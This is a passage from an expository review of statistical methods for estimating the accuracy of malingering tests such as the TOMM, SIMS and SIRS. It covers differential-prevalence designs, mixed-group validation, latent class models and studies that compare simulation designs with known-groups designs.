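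The gap is in the predicted direction, but the incentive may not explain all of it. One of the four studies gave the TOMM to people with mild cognitive impairment (average age 78) and people with Parkinson's disease (average age 64), and few failed it (3 of 38 and 1 of 40, respectively). Many of the other studies used the Word Memory Test with younger patients who had head injuries, epilepsy or psychiatric disorders. The two sets of studies therefore differ in test, illness and age as well as in incentive.

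Illness alone can be associated with much bigger differences. In one of the studies, 46 of 64 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders (72 per cent) failed the Word Memory Test, compared with 16 of 63 patients with other psychiatric conditions and 2 of 20 with neurological ones. The report did not mention incentives. By contrast, in a study of 2,463 Canadian students, all seeking an ADHD diagnosis to get disability support, between 9 and 11 per cent failed, depending on the test. Although all the students had something to gain, they failed about as often as patients did when researchers had excluded anyone with an incentive. Comparing the students with the patients with schizophrenia would have suggested that incentives make people less likely to fail.

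Clinical researchers have also been careless about checking who had an incentive. Twelve of the 47 studies did not mention external gain. Of the other 35, only seven explained how the researchers had checked for it, for example by asking patients or reading their records. In one study of patients with multiple sclerosis, 17 per cent were applying for disability benefits, and the researchers did not know whether another 30 per cent were. When people with something to gain are put in the "no incentive" group, the two groups become more alike, and a good indicator will seem less effective than it is.

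With an average test (69 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity), the failure rates of 10 and 16 per cent imply that nobody in the first set of studies and about 10 per cent of patients in the second were feigning or otherwise not trying. If specificity were 95 per cent, the same rates would imply about 8 and 17 per cent. The estimates are therefore sensitive to small errors in specificity, which is itself estimated from other, fallible studies.

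### A test on real people

Like known-groups designs, differential-prevalence designs study real claimants with real money at stake. Their advantage over known-groups designs is that researchers assign people to groups by their circumstances, usually from a case file, and not by another validity test, which avoids criterion contamination. Researchers also do not need to drop doubtful cases, so careful feigners and severely impaired honest patients stay in the sample in the proportions in which they occur.

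The design can also reveal that an indicator is failing. Suppose a new test separates student simulators from patients almost perfectly, but flags real injury claimants no more often than similar patients with nothing to gain. Either very few claimants are feigning or the test misses the way they feign. A developer with only the simulation results would have had no reason to investigate.

A group with little to gain from feigning is useful even without a comparison group, because its failure rate sets an upper limit on the test's false-positive rate in that group. In the four clinical studies that excluded incentives, 10 per cent of patients failed, so the average false-positive rate among them was at most 10 per cent, and nobody had to decide which patients were honest to work this out. But the limit applies only to patients like those in the four studies. For patients with schizophrenia,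 the corresponding limit from the study above would be 72 per cent, which is too high to be of much use.

Researchers could strengthen the design by retesting the same people once the incentive is gone. If claimants were exaggerating, their scores should improve after the case ends, and their injuries, education and personality would be the same on both occasions. An older theory, "compensation neurosis", held that patients tend to recover when their cases settle, but Lanyon and Almer cite a review by Mendelson whose data showed that this does not always happen. This finding is hard to interpret because people who stay disabled after being paid may have been honest from the start, or they may find it difficult to recover in public after years of telling family and employers that they cannot work.

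## Estimating accuracy when no group is correctly labelled

When an indicator flags 22 per cent of litigants and 12 per cent of other patients, many combinations of sensitivity, specificity and base rates could explain the result. Researchers can narrow these down with mixed-group validation if they have a good estimate of how many people in each group are feigning. If everyone has taken at least three tests, they can use latent class analysis, which also estimates the base rate. Neither method requires deciding whether any particular person is feigning.

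### Mixed-group validation

The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Paul Meehl described mixed-group validation in 1966. Frederick's *Mixed group validation* (2000) proposed it for malingering research as an alternative to known-groups designs, which require certainty that the groups are correctly labelled.

Suppose researchers believe that 30 per cent of the litigants and 5 per cent of the other patients are feigning. The formula for the share flagged then gives one equation for each group, where F is the false-positive rate (1 − Sp):

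Litigants: 0.22 = 0.30 × Se + 0.70 × F

Other patients: 0.12 = 0.05 × Se + 0.95 × F

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.10 = 0.25 × (Se − F), so Se is 0.40 higher than F. Substituting F + 0.40 for Se in the second equation gives 0.12 = F + 0.02, so F is 0.10. The specificity is therefore 90 per cent and the sensitivity is 50 per cent.

The answer is only as good as the base rates. If the researchers keep 5 per cent for the other patients but assume a different figure for the litigants, the same flag rates lead to very different conclusions:

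| Assumed feigning among litigants | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 89% |
| 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 91% |
| 15% | 107% | 93% |

Guessing a base rate of 20 per cent when the true rate is 30 would make a mediocre test look good. The result in the last row is impossible, so researchers would at least know that something was wrong, but nothing about the figures of 33 and 75 per cent would alert them. Published estimates for legal cases range from near zero to 50 per cent, so the base rate assumed in every row of the table is defensible. An early paper on clinical judgement, *Man vs Model of Man*, already treated unknown base rates as a reason why the method would not help.

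Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the base rates of 30 and 5 per cent are exactly right, a study with 200 people in each group would have a 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity of about 25 to 75 per cent. Narrowing that to 10 points either way would take nearly 1,300 people in each group. The same 400 people would give a much narrower interval for specificity, about 84 to 96 per cent. If researchers plot the share flagged in each group against its base rate, the points should fall on a straight line, whose height is the false-positive rate at a base rate of zero and the sensitivity at a base rate of 100 per cent. Most real groups have low base rates, so researchers must extend the line a long way to reach the sensitivity, which makes that estimate less precise.

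The line is straight only if the test works equally well in every group. If stress made honest litigants fail 14 per cent of the time instead of 10, the test would flag 24.8 per cent of litigants, and the researchers would estimate a sensitivity of 61 per cent instead of 50. In *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* (2014), Jewsbury and Bowden worked out the effects of breaking such assumptions and recommended sample sizes for various conditions. Their earlier paper, *Considerations Underlying the Use of Mixed Group Validation* (2013), noted that researchers had not thoroughly explored which study designs suit the method.

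Psychologists have applied mixed-group validation to the TOMM and, in a study of feigned emotional distress after workplace injuries, to the MMPI-2. In *A Bayesian Approach to Mixed Group Validation of Performance Validity Tests* (2015), Mossman, Miller and colleagues point out that the usual versions of the method can give vague, biased or logically impossible results in simulations. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. It cannot produce a sensitivity above 100 per cent, because the prior gives no weight to such values. Researchers can also enter a base rate as a range instead of a single guess. Mossman and colleagues applied their Bayesian version to published TOMM data, allowing for the type of people studied and whether they were in litigation, and got results consistent with earlier publications.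 That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since many of the earlier studies had the faults the method is meant to avoid.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis treats feigning as a hidden (latent) property that divides the sample into two classes. Researchers give everyone several tests and look at how often people fail each combination of tests. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, a paper on Chagas disease, calls the approach the most widely used alternative in medicine when no definitive test is available.

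Three pass-or-fail tests produce eight possible patterns of results. The shares of people with each pattern must add up to 100 per cent, so the data supply seven independent numbers, enough to match the seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests supply only three numbers for five unknowns, and *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* explains that researchers then need prior information about at least two of the unknowns. Four tests supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six to check whether the model fits.

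The calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that failing one test does not make a feigner more likely to fail another, and the same is true of honest people. Any tendency for failures to occur together in the whole sample then comes from mixing the two classes.

In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 litigants were feigning, and each of the three tests had a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Researchers would see only that 487 people failed no tests, 296 failed one, 166 failed two and 51 failed all three. To keep the algebra short, assume they know that the three tests are equally accurate. Then 26 per cent of people fail any given test, 10.6 per cent fail any given pair, and 5.06 per cent fail all three.

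If failures on two tests were unrelated, only 0.26², or 6.76 per cent, would fail both. The excess of 0.0384 comes from the mixture of classes, and with D standing for Se − F it satisfies:

b(1 − b)D² = 0.0384

A similar excess for all three tests is 0.0506 − 3 × 0.26 × 0.106 + 2 × 0.26³, or 0.00307, and it satisfies:

b(1 − b)(1 − 2b)D³ = 0.00307

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (1 − 2b)D = 0.08. Since (1 − 2b)² equals 1 − 4b(1 − b), D² is 0.08² + 4 × 0.0384 = 0.16, so both D and b are 0.4. The false-positive rate is 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.10 and the sensitivity is 0.50, so the researchers have recovered all the true figures without labelling anyone.

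D could also be −0.4, which would mean that 60 per cent of people were feigning and that they failed less often than honest people. Researchers rule this out by assuming that feigners fail more often.

A more practical difficulty is that the whole solution depends on the figure of 0.00307. In a sample of 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.0034, larger than the figure itself, so the estimated base rate could easily fall anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent. Researchers can improve the estimate with more tests, graded scores instead of passes and failures, or a prior.

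### The TOMM without a gold standard

Mossman, Wygant and Gervais applied a Bayesian latent class model to validity tests in 2012. *Trial 1 versus Trial 2 of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Mossman, Wygant and colleagues, 2017) used a similar model to compare the test's two trials. According to the manual, examiners should use the second trial and treat fewer than 45 correct answers out of 50 as feigning. Some psychologists prefer the first trial, because some examinees have noticed how easy the test is by the second.

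The data came from 2,627 consecutive people examined at Gervais's practice in Edmonton, Canada. The researchers kept the 1,198 who were pursuing a claim and had taken the TOMM, the Word Memory Test and the Computerized Assessment of Response Bias (CARB). Three quarters had workers' compensation claims. Most had chronic pain, anxiety or depression, and only 15 had a head injury as their main diagnosis. The researchers also had results from the forced-choice part of the California Verbal Learning Test, a word-list test, for 843 of the 1,198.

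They ran the analysis in two ways. In the "agnostic" version, they used only the test scores. In the "partial truth" version for the first trial, they also labelled the clearest cases in advance. They put 146 people with extremely poor results, including everyone who scored below 45 on the second trial, in the feigning class, and 35 people with perfect scores on every test in the honest class. The table gives the estimated AUCs, with 95 per cent intervals for the agnostic version:

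| Test | Agnostic | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|
| Word Memory Test | 0.91 (0.84–0.96) | 0.92 |
| TOMM, first trial | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.85 |
| TOMM, second trial | 0.76 (0.69–0.82) | 0.78 |
| CARB | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) | 0.73 |
| Word-list forced choice | 0.73 (0.65–0.80) | 0.74 |

The first trial of the TOMM had a higher AUC than the second, but the second was at least as good at identifying people who were almost certainly feigning. Other researchers have reported AUCs above 0.90 for the first trial. Mossman and his colleagues attribute their lower figure to including doubtful cases that others exclude.

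The estimated base rate of feigning was 29 to 32 per cent, depending on the analysis. Assuming a rate of 30 per cent, the manual's cutoff would identify only about a third of feigners. A person with 47 or 48 correct on the second trial would pass comfortably by the manual but have a 91 per cent probability of feigning. Even with a perfect score, the probability would be 17 per cent. About 150 of the 900 people with perfect scores would therefore be feigners, roughly four in ten of all the feigners in the sample.

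Using both trials, the researchers identified 250 people with at least an 80 per cent probability of feigning. They used their model to estimate that 241 of the 250 were feigning, and that these were about two thirds of all the feigners. Nobody had independent evidence about the 250 people to check these figures.

The estimated base rate also depends partly on the prior. The model would not converge without one, so the researchers used a prior that made a base rate between 10 and 60 per cent almost certain. Its mean was 32 per cent, very close to the final estimates. The data did narrow the range, to between 23 and 38 per cent in one analysis. Two other models converged poorly and gave some results that seemed implausible to the researchers, such as base rates below 20 per cent and AUCs above 0.90 for several tests. The researchers may well have been right to reject these models, but judging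 a result implausible requires some earlier belief about the right answer.

### Correlated errors

Conditional independence is doubtful for tests that work in similar ways. Mossman and his co-workers wanted to analyse both trials of the TOMM together, but the two sets of scores agreed so closely that the model took the TOMM results as the true classification, so they had to analyse the trials separately. The remaining tests are still similar, since all of them ask people to recognise something they saw or heard earlier. An honest but slightly inattentive person could lose a few points on each, and the model would count those shared losses as evidence of feigning. The 91 per cent probability for a score of 47 or 48 may therefore be too high.

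Honest people's results on different effort measures appear to correlate. Researchers who pooled 22 samples of people believed to be making a normal effort found an average correlation of 0.31.

Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 litigants are feigning and that each of three tests has a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Now, though, half the feigners are clumsy and fail each test 70 per cent of the time, while the other half are careful and fail 30 per cent of the time. Among the 600 honest people, 100 are impaired and fail each test 35 per cent of the time, and the rest fail 5 per cent of the time. Researchers who assumed that the tests' errors were independent within each group would overestimate sensitivity at 63 per cent and specificity at 91 per cent, and underestimate the base rate at 31 per cent. Their model would still fit the data perfectly, because three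 tests provide only enough data to estimate the model, with none left to check it.

Errors of this kind usually make the tests look more accurate than they are. Mossman and colleagues acknowledge that latent class methods give upper limits for accuracy, because these methods fit the classes that minimise the tests' apparent errors.

Researchers do not have to assume complete independence. They can combine tests with different formats, such as a picture-memory test and a questionnaire, or add terms to the model that allow for correlated errors. With four or more tests, they can also check whether the simpler model fits. These steps help, but every added term is another unknown to estimate. Very different tests may also detect different kinds of feigning, as when Fox and Vincent's students exaggerated their distress but passed the TOMM, and a model with only two classes would then be wrong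 for that reason.

### What the hidden class consists of

Even a model that fits perfectly does not show what separates the two classes. In the example with 400 feigners, the counts of 487, 296, 166 and 51 would be the same if those 400 people were honest but too exhausted or medicated to concentrate, and so failed each test half the time. The label "malingering" is the researchers' interpretation.

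Mossman and his co-workers give the deliberately silly example of an examiner who detects malingering by counting the letters in a person's last name. Repeated counts would agree almost perfectly, so the method could appear very accurate. They warn against mistaking reliability, which is how consistently something is measured, for validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales for a syndrome* raises a similar question. It used a latent class model to estimate the accuracy of three scales for a Chinese medicine syndrome in stroke patients. The calculation would produce a sensitivity and a specificity whether or not the syndrome is a distinct condition.

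The model will also put malingerers in the honest class if they recognise validity tests, do well on them and fake only on the ordinary memory tests. Mossman and his co-workers doubt this was common in their sample, because so many people did extremely badly, but they accept that some may have done it.

Researchers can check the method by testing it on people whose status they know. *A Bayesian latent group analysis for detecting poor effort* describes two such experiments, one with a simulation design and one that mixed stroke patients with volunteers coached to malinger. In both, the model detected a high proportion of the simulators, while the below-chance criterion detected few, and coaching made little difference. Ortega, Labrenz and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Bayesian Latent Group Analysis*, also reported high accuracy with a model that estimates each examinee's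 effort individually. These results show that the hidden class can correspond to deliberate feigning, but not that it does so among real claimants, where some of the people who do badly may be tired, distracted or uninterested.

The partial-truth analysis also answers the objection, because it ties the feigning class to 146 people whose scores are hard to explain except by feigning. Mossman and his co-workers ruled out severe cognitive impairment as far as they could, and most of these people had travelled to the appointment alone. The AUCs hardly changed, which suggests that the model had already found much the same class without this information. But these were the most blatant cases, so they provide little evidence about people near the boundary.

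Psychologists also lack an agreed standard for many other conditions, and the method is still spreading. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* (2025) applies it to mental health. According to its introduction, a faulty criterion tends to make new tests look worse than they are. Latent class analysis avoids that bias but can make tests look better than they are, as in the example with clumsy and careful feigners.

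### Whether feigning is a category or a matter of degree

Sensitivity and specificity assume that people are either feigners or honest responders. If exaggeration varies smoothly from none to total, there may be no natural place to divide them. Meehl dealt with this problem in the 1960s in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*. He compared it to the early description of a new disease, when a physician has noticed that certain signs occur together but cannot yet say what the disease is.

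Meehl and others developed taxometric analysis to find out whether a set of scores reflects distinct categories or a continuum. In one procedure, researchers sort people by their score on one indicator, cut the list in two at every possible point, and compare the two parts' average scores on a second indicator at each cut. If there are two distinct kinds of people, the difference tends to be largest near the cut that separates them best, so a graph of the differences peaks in the middle. On a continuum, the difference tends to be smallest in the middle and to rise towards the ends.

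*Are Exaggerated Health Complaints Continuous or Categorical* reports such an analysis of 1,240 forensic and psychiatric patients who had completed a scale of overstated health problems. All three procedures pointed to a continuum. Researchers reached the same conclusion when they analysed the TOMM together with other memory tests, questionnaire scales and the SIRS in 506 people. The result is typical of psychology. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues reviewed 317 taxometric findings on personality and mental disorder, and those supporting a continuum outnumbered those supporting categories by five to one.

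A latent class model with two classes will divide people into two groups even when they differ only by degree. Suppose 1,000 people's chances of failing each of three tests were spread evenly between 0 and 52 per cent. Researchers fitting the model would conclude that half of them were feigning and that each test had a sensitivity of 41 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. The model would fit perfectly, and those figures are not unusual for a real validity test.

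Mossman and his co-workers accept that people feign to different degrees and for different reasons, but still think it makes sense to distinguish people who do their best from those who do not. This is reasonable if the two groups differ in intention, while the degrees refer to how much people exaggerate. Taxpayers, for example, either deliberately understate their income or don't, although the amounts vary widely. The taxometric studies measured how much people exaggerated, so they cannot rule out a sharp difference in intention. But validity tests also measure only the extent of exaggeration, and a patient who slightly overstates real pain may not know whether he intends to deceive.

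If the tests can measure only the extent of exaggeration, their sensitivity depends on how much exaggeration counts as feigning. The same test will catch most feigners if researchers count only gross exaggeration, as the definition of malingering requires, but will miss most of them if researchers count every deliberate wrong answer.

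## What happens when the designs are applied to the same test

Rogers advises researchers to test an indicator on both simulators and known groups and compare the results. Few have done this with people from the same population. De Marchi and Balboni (2018), in *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, did so in prisons in northern Italy, using four scales. These were the SIMS, the nine-item Negative Impression Management (NIM) scale from the Personality Assessment Inventory, and the Fp and Fc scales from the MMPI-2. Fp consists of 27 items that psychiatric patients rarely endorse, and Fc of 51 that criminal offenders rarely endorse.

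### Two designs in the same prisons

The researchers recruited 151 male inmates, most of them awaiting trial. Everyone first completed the SCL-90-R, a 90-item checklist of psychological symptoms over the past week. De Marchi and Balboni then formed four groups:

| Group | Number | Psychiatric diagnosis | Checklist score | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine patients | 35 | Before and after imprisonment | High | Answer honestly |
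| Suspected malingerers | 22 | Only after imprisonment | Low | Answer honestly |
| Simulators | 35 | None | Low | Feign mental illness |
| Healthy controls | 36 | None | Low | Answer honestly |

The patients and suspected malingerers made up the known-groups comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the men with no psychiatric history to feign or answer honestly. They dropped 23 men who fitted none of the four descriptions, which left 128.

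De Marchi and Balboni say that inmates can get a psychiatric diagnosis quite easily, especially if they complain of anxiety or depression, and that a diagnosis usually brings a prescription. They therefore suspected men who had no diagnosis before prison, got one there, and yet reported few symptoms on the checklist.

| Scale | d, simulation | AUC, simulation | d, known groups | AUC, known groups |
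|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 3.80 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| NIM | 2.83 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Fp | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Fc | 1.74 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.39 |

All four scales separated simulators from healthy controls, but three did no better than chance at separating suspected malingerers from patients. Those three had AUCs below 0.5, so the suspected malingerers tended to have slightly less suspicious scores than the patients, although differences this small could be due to chance.

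The evidence that the SIMS still distinguished the suspects from the patients is weak, although De Marchi and Balboni conclude that it did. The SIMS had an AUC of 0.55, only one standard error above chance. The suspects averaged 20.4 points and the patients 15.1, and a simple comparison of those averages gives a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers got a significant result from a test that pools the variation in all four groups.

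With a cutoff of 14 or more, the SIMS flagged every simulator and 17 per cent of the healthy controls in the simulation. In the known-groups comparison, it flagged 77 per cent of the suspected malingerers and 51 per cent of the genuine patients. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of feigning by about 6 in the simulation and by 1.5 in the known-groups comparison. De Marchi and Balboni accept that the SIMS had poor specificity and warn against using it alone.

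### Why the results differed

The two comparisons differed in their honest groups as well as in their feigners. The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to separate the two effects, by comparing the simulators with the genuine patients:

| Scale | Simulators and healthy controls (d) | Simulators and patients (d) | Suspected malingerers and patients (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 3.80 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
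| NIM | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| Fp | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Fc | 1.74 | 1.24 | −0.06 |

Using patients instead of healthy men as the honest group accounts for about half of the drop for the SIMS and between a fifth and a third of it for the other scales. Real illness raises SIMS scores, and *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* reports that honest patients scored 1.2 standard deviations above healthy people. If scores vary equally in every group, a simulation study that finds a d of 2.5 against healthy people would find about 1.3 against such patients, and the AUC would fall from 0.96 to 0.82.

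The rest of the drop comes from replacing the simulators with the suspected malingerers, who may not have been malingering. A man who became anxious after his arrest, took medication and felt better would fit the researchers' description of a suspect. De Marchi and Balboni acknowledge that such a history does not by itself indicate malingering and that their criteria were somewhat arbitrary.

The checklist may even have sorted people the wrong way round. Someone who exaggerates to a prison doctor might also exaggerate on a symptom checklist, but the researchers suspected only men who reported few symptoms. They dropped three men who were first diagnosed in prison and had high checklist scores, and wrote that they would expect no malingering in such a group. Those three could just as easily have been the most likely to be exaggerating.

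The checklist also affected who counted as a genuine patient. Of the 51 men with diagnoses both before and after imprisonment, the researchers dropped 16 because they reported few current symptoms. The remaining 35 had the most complaints and so were the most likely to score high on the SIMS, which flagged 18 of them (51 per cent). If none of the 16 would have reached the cutoff, the rate among all 51 men would have been 35 per cent.

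De Marchi and Balboni defend the checklist as an independent criterion because its scores hardly correlated with the SIMS (−0.14). But that figure covers all 128 men, including the simulators, who answered the checklist honestly and feigned on the SIMS a few days later. Their low checklist scores and very high SIMS scores would hide any positive correlation among the men who answered both honestly. De Marchi and Balboni also cite an earlier study that found a positive correlation.

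The researchers told the suspected malingerers to answer honestly, and the men had nothing to gain from the study. De Marchi and Balboni argue that malingering becomes a habit once a person starts. But these men had reported few symptoms on the checklist only days before, which doesn't fit such a habit. If they had feigned to get a prescription and then answered the researchers truthfully, a test that did not flag them was working properly.

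The simulation probably made the scales look too good. The simulators, men who were told to answer as if they were psychiatric patients, endorsed an average of 37.5 of the 75 SIMS items. Puente-López's Spanish students, who had read a detailed story about an accident and a compensation claim, averaged 22.0. The random assignment also produced unbalanced groups, with 29 Italians among the 35 simulators but only 15 among the 36 healthy controls. Chance would produce an imbalance this large less than once in a thousand assignments. All the men were fluent in Italian, though, so language is unlikely to explain the results.

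### A Chinese study with the opposite result

In *Detection of malingering*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) used simulation and known-groups designs to test a Chinese translation of the SIRS-2, a structured interview about symptoms. For the simulation, they randomly assigned 80 university students to feign mental illness or answer honestly, and gave the feigners information about common symptoms. They also interviewed 40 psychiatric inpatients, more than half of whom had schizophrenia. For the known-groups comparison, forensic experts interviewed 100 people at two forensic psychiatry centres, reviewed their histories and information from the police, and classified 20 as malingering and 80 as honest.

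The results section gives the interview a sensitivity of only 0.20 for simulators but 0.85 for suspected malingerers, with a specificity of 1.00 in both cases. On these figures, the interview detected suspected malingerers far better than simulators, the reverse of the Italian result.

The figure of 0.20 is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's classification table shows that the interview flagged 24 of the 40 simulators, or 60 per cent, and the discussion gives the same percentage. Those 24 simulators were 20 per cent of all 120 participants, so the researchers seem to have divided by the wrong total. The table for the known groups also wrongly lists 120 honest examinees instead of 80. The published effect sizes do not match the published averages either.

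With the mistake corrected, the test flags 24 of 40 simulators (60 per cent) and 17 of 20 suspected malingerers (85 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 43 to 75 per cent and 62 to 97 per cent, so the true sensitivities could be the same.

Recalculating the effect sizes from the published averages makes the two designs look more alike. Across the interview's eight main scales, the simulators differed from the honest students by an average d of 3.3 and from the inpatients by 2.1. The suspected malingerers differed from the honest forensic examinees by 2.2. The average difference is almost the same in both designs when the honest group consists of psychiatric patients.

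That agreement hides some differences in how people feigned. The averages on four of the scales show them:

| Scale | Simulators | Inpatients | Suspected malingerers | Honest forensic examinees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symptoms | 10.2 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Symptom combinations | 11.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Improbable or absurd symptoms | 9.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Severity of symptoms | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

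The students claimed more rare and absurd symptoms than the suspected malingerers, who described their symptoms as more severe. Liu and colleagues suggest that the students were harder to detect because they knew little about mental illness and had no significant financial incentive. Ignorance could explain the absurd claims, but those should have made the students easier to detect. A better explanation is that the students varied more. Their standard deviation on the severity scale was 4.7, compared with 1.8 among the suspected malingerers, and some students may have feigned too little to reach the cutoff.

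The experts' classifications could also have raised the sensitivity for the suspected malingerers. The experts presumably classified people as malingering when the feigning was noticeable in an interview, and the SIRS-2 is also an interview. If they mistook any careful feigners for honest people, the SIRS-2 missed them too, because it flagged none of the 80 people classified as honest. The specificity of 1.00 would still be correct, but the sensitivity would be too high.

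### The accuracy of the SIRS

Green and Rosenfeld's *Evaluating the Gold Standard* (2011) combined 26 studies of the original SIRS. As the Italian study would suggest, the interview classified simulators more accurately than suspected malingerers, and it misclassified genuine patients as feigning significantly more often than it did people from non-clinical groups. Studies published after the SIRS manual found higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the manual reported.

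De Marchi and Balboni report that the meta-analysis found a sensitivity of 0.49 and a specificity of 0.95. That sensitivity is hard to reconcile with some later results. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* describes a study by Tarescavage and Glassmire, who identified 39 probable feigners among criminal defendants in a high-security hospital. The SIRS flagged 34 of them (87 per cent). But these people had already scored high on at least one other measure of feigning, usually the M-FAST interview, so they were probably easier to detect than most feigners.

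The revised SIRS-2 flagged only 21 of the same 39 people, or 54 per cent. It keeps the original questions and main scales but adds rules for reaching a verdict, intended to reduce false positives among severely traumatised patients. In most of the disagreements, the SIRS-2 classified as indeterminate people whom the SIRS had classified as feigning. *A Detailed Analysis of SIRS Versus SIRS-2 Critiques* defends the revision and objects that researchers comparing the two versions have merged the SIRS-2's four categories of result. The objection matters for the 54 per cent sensitivity, which counts indeterminate results as misses even though the interview has not classified those people as honest.

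Liu and colleagues describe a simpler rule that counts the scales in the probable or definite feigning range, as the original SIRS does. Their figures are therefore better evidence about the original scoring than about the new rules.

### The accuracy of the SIMS

More studies have used the SIMS, so the design's effect on its results is easier to see. The table combines the Italian figures with others from Shura, Ord and Worthen's 2021 review, *Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology*. All cutoffs are between 14 and 17 points.

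| People feigning or suspected of it | Honest group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students told to feign | Students | 96% | 88% |
| Inmates told to feign | Inmates from the general prison population | 90% | 97% |
| Italian inmates told to feign | Inmates with no psychiatric history | 100% | 83% |
| Psychiatric inpatients told to feign | Psychiatric inpatients | 93% | 28% |
| Community volunteers told to feign | People with mild intellectual disability | 88% | 23% |
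| Inmates whom prison staff suspected | Inmates in psychiatric care | 85% | 40% |
| Italian inmates suspected from their history | Inmates with a psychiatric history | 77% | 49% |
| Legal cases in which the SIRS indicated feigning | Legal cases in which it did not | 100% | 61–65% |

The first five rows are simulation studies and the last three are known-groups studies. The SIMS had a specificity of 83 per cent or more when the honest people were healthy, and 65 per cent or less when they were patients or examinees. The lowest specificities came from simulation studies with the right kind of comparison group for the condition being faked. So a known-groups study may give a lower specificity than a simulation study simply because its honest group has more symptoms.

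Sensitivity varied less, and it was highest where researchers used the SIRS as the criterion. SIMS and SIRS scores correlated at 0.81 in the study of inmates whom prison staff suspected of malingering. When Edens, Truong and Otto tested two newer SIMS scales on that study's inmates in psychiatric care, the scales identified the staff's suspects no better than chance. According to Palo Alto University, the results improved appreciably when the researchers used the SIRS to identify malingerers. As with the MMPI-2-RF, the result depended on how the researchers identified feigners.

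The pooled evidence supports the same reading. Van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*, reviewed 31 accuracy studies with 4,009 completed questionnaires. Shura and colleagues report sensitivities from 63 to 100 per cent, specificities from 23 to 100 per cent and d values from 0.5 to 4.7 in simulation studies. In known-groups studies with the lower cutoffs, they report sensitivities from 75 to 100 per cent and specificities from 37 to 93 per cent. For both designs together, *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* gives a sensitivity of about 91 per cent and a specificity of about 65 per cent at the higher of the usual cutoffs. At those values, a positive result multiplies the odds of feigning by only about 2.6.

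Van Impelen and colleagues concluded that the SIMS had satisfactory sensitivity but substandard specificity, and suggested raising the cutoff or combining it with other tests. Raising the cutoff can reduce sensitivity considerably. For the psychiatric inpatients in the table, who had extensive trauma histories, a specificity of 98 per cent required a score above 44, which reduced the sensitivity from 93 to 60 per cent.

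### The SIMS in clinics

Data from ordinary clinics allow a comparison using the third design, differential prevalence. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*, combined 40 samples, totalling 8,844 patients examined outside the courts. Overall, 36 per cent scored above 16. The figure was 21 per cent in the eight samples from which researchers had excluded patients with a possible external incentive, and 54 per cent in the seven samples from the US Veterans Administration, where treatment results can affect decisions about benefits.

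A working test should produce differences in this direction, but the patients also differed in other ways. About 42 per cent of patients with psychological conditions failed, compared with 16 per cent of those with neuropsychological conditions such as dementia. Two of the eight samples without incentives contained only neuropsychological patients. These included 20 people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, and none of the 20 failed.

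The 21 per cent figure means that specificity in the eight samples averaged at least 79 per cent, if the researchers really had excluded everyone with something to gain. That is better than most known-groups studies in the table suggest. But failure rates varied widely by diagnosis. In an Italian sample of 89 patients with a psychotic disorder and no known incentive to feign, 59 (66 per cent) scored above 16. Another symptom validity test, the IOP-29, flagged only 18 per cent of them at its standard cutoff and 7 per cent at its clinical one, which makes it even harder to believe that two thirds were feigning.

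Puente-López and colleagues criticise the two common ways of interpreting such failures. Some researchers count every failure in a clinic as feigning, while others, including van Impelen and colleagues, assume that all patients are honest and count every failure as a false positive. Both approaches classify patients as feigning or honest without checking any of them. Puente-López and colleagues think that some of the failures, but not all, reflect invalid responding.

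### What agreement between designs can support

Simulation and known-groups studies usually go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is valuable. If an indicator has similar sensitivity in both, the artificial instructions in the first or the faulty labels in the second are less likely to explain the whole result.

Agreement between designs is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. For example, on the MMPI scales for rare answers, simulators and examinees classified as malingering by the SIRS-2 both scored more than 2 standard deviations above genuine patients. But both groups tend to claim improbable symptoms, so neither comparison tests how well the scales detect malingerers who avoid such claims.

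Agreement on specificity may be even weaker evidence of accuracy. A researcher who compares both the simulators and the suspected malingerers with the same 80 patients will get the same specificity twice, and both figures will be wrong if some of the patients were feigning. Using a separate group of patients for each comparison would provide a real check.

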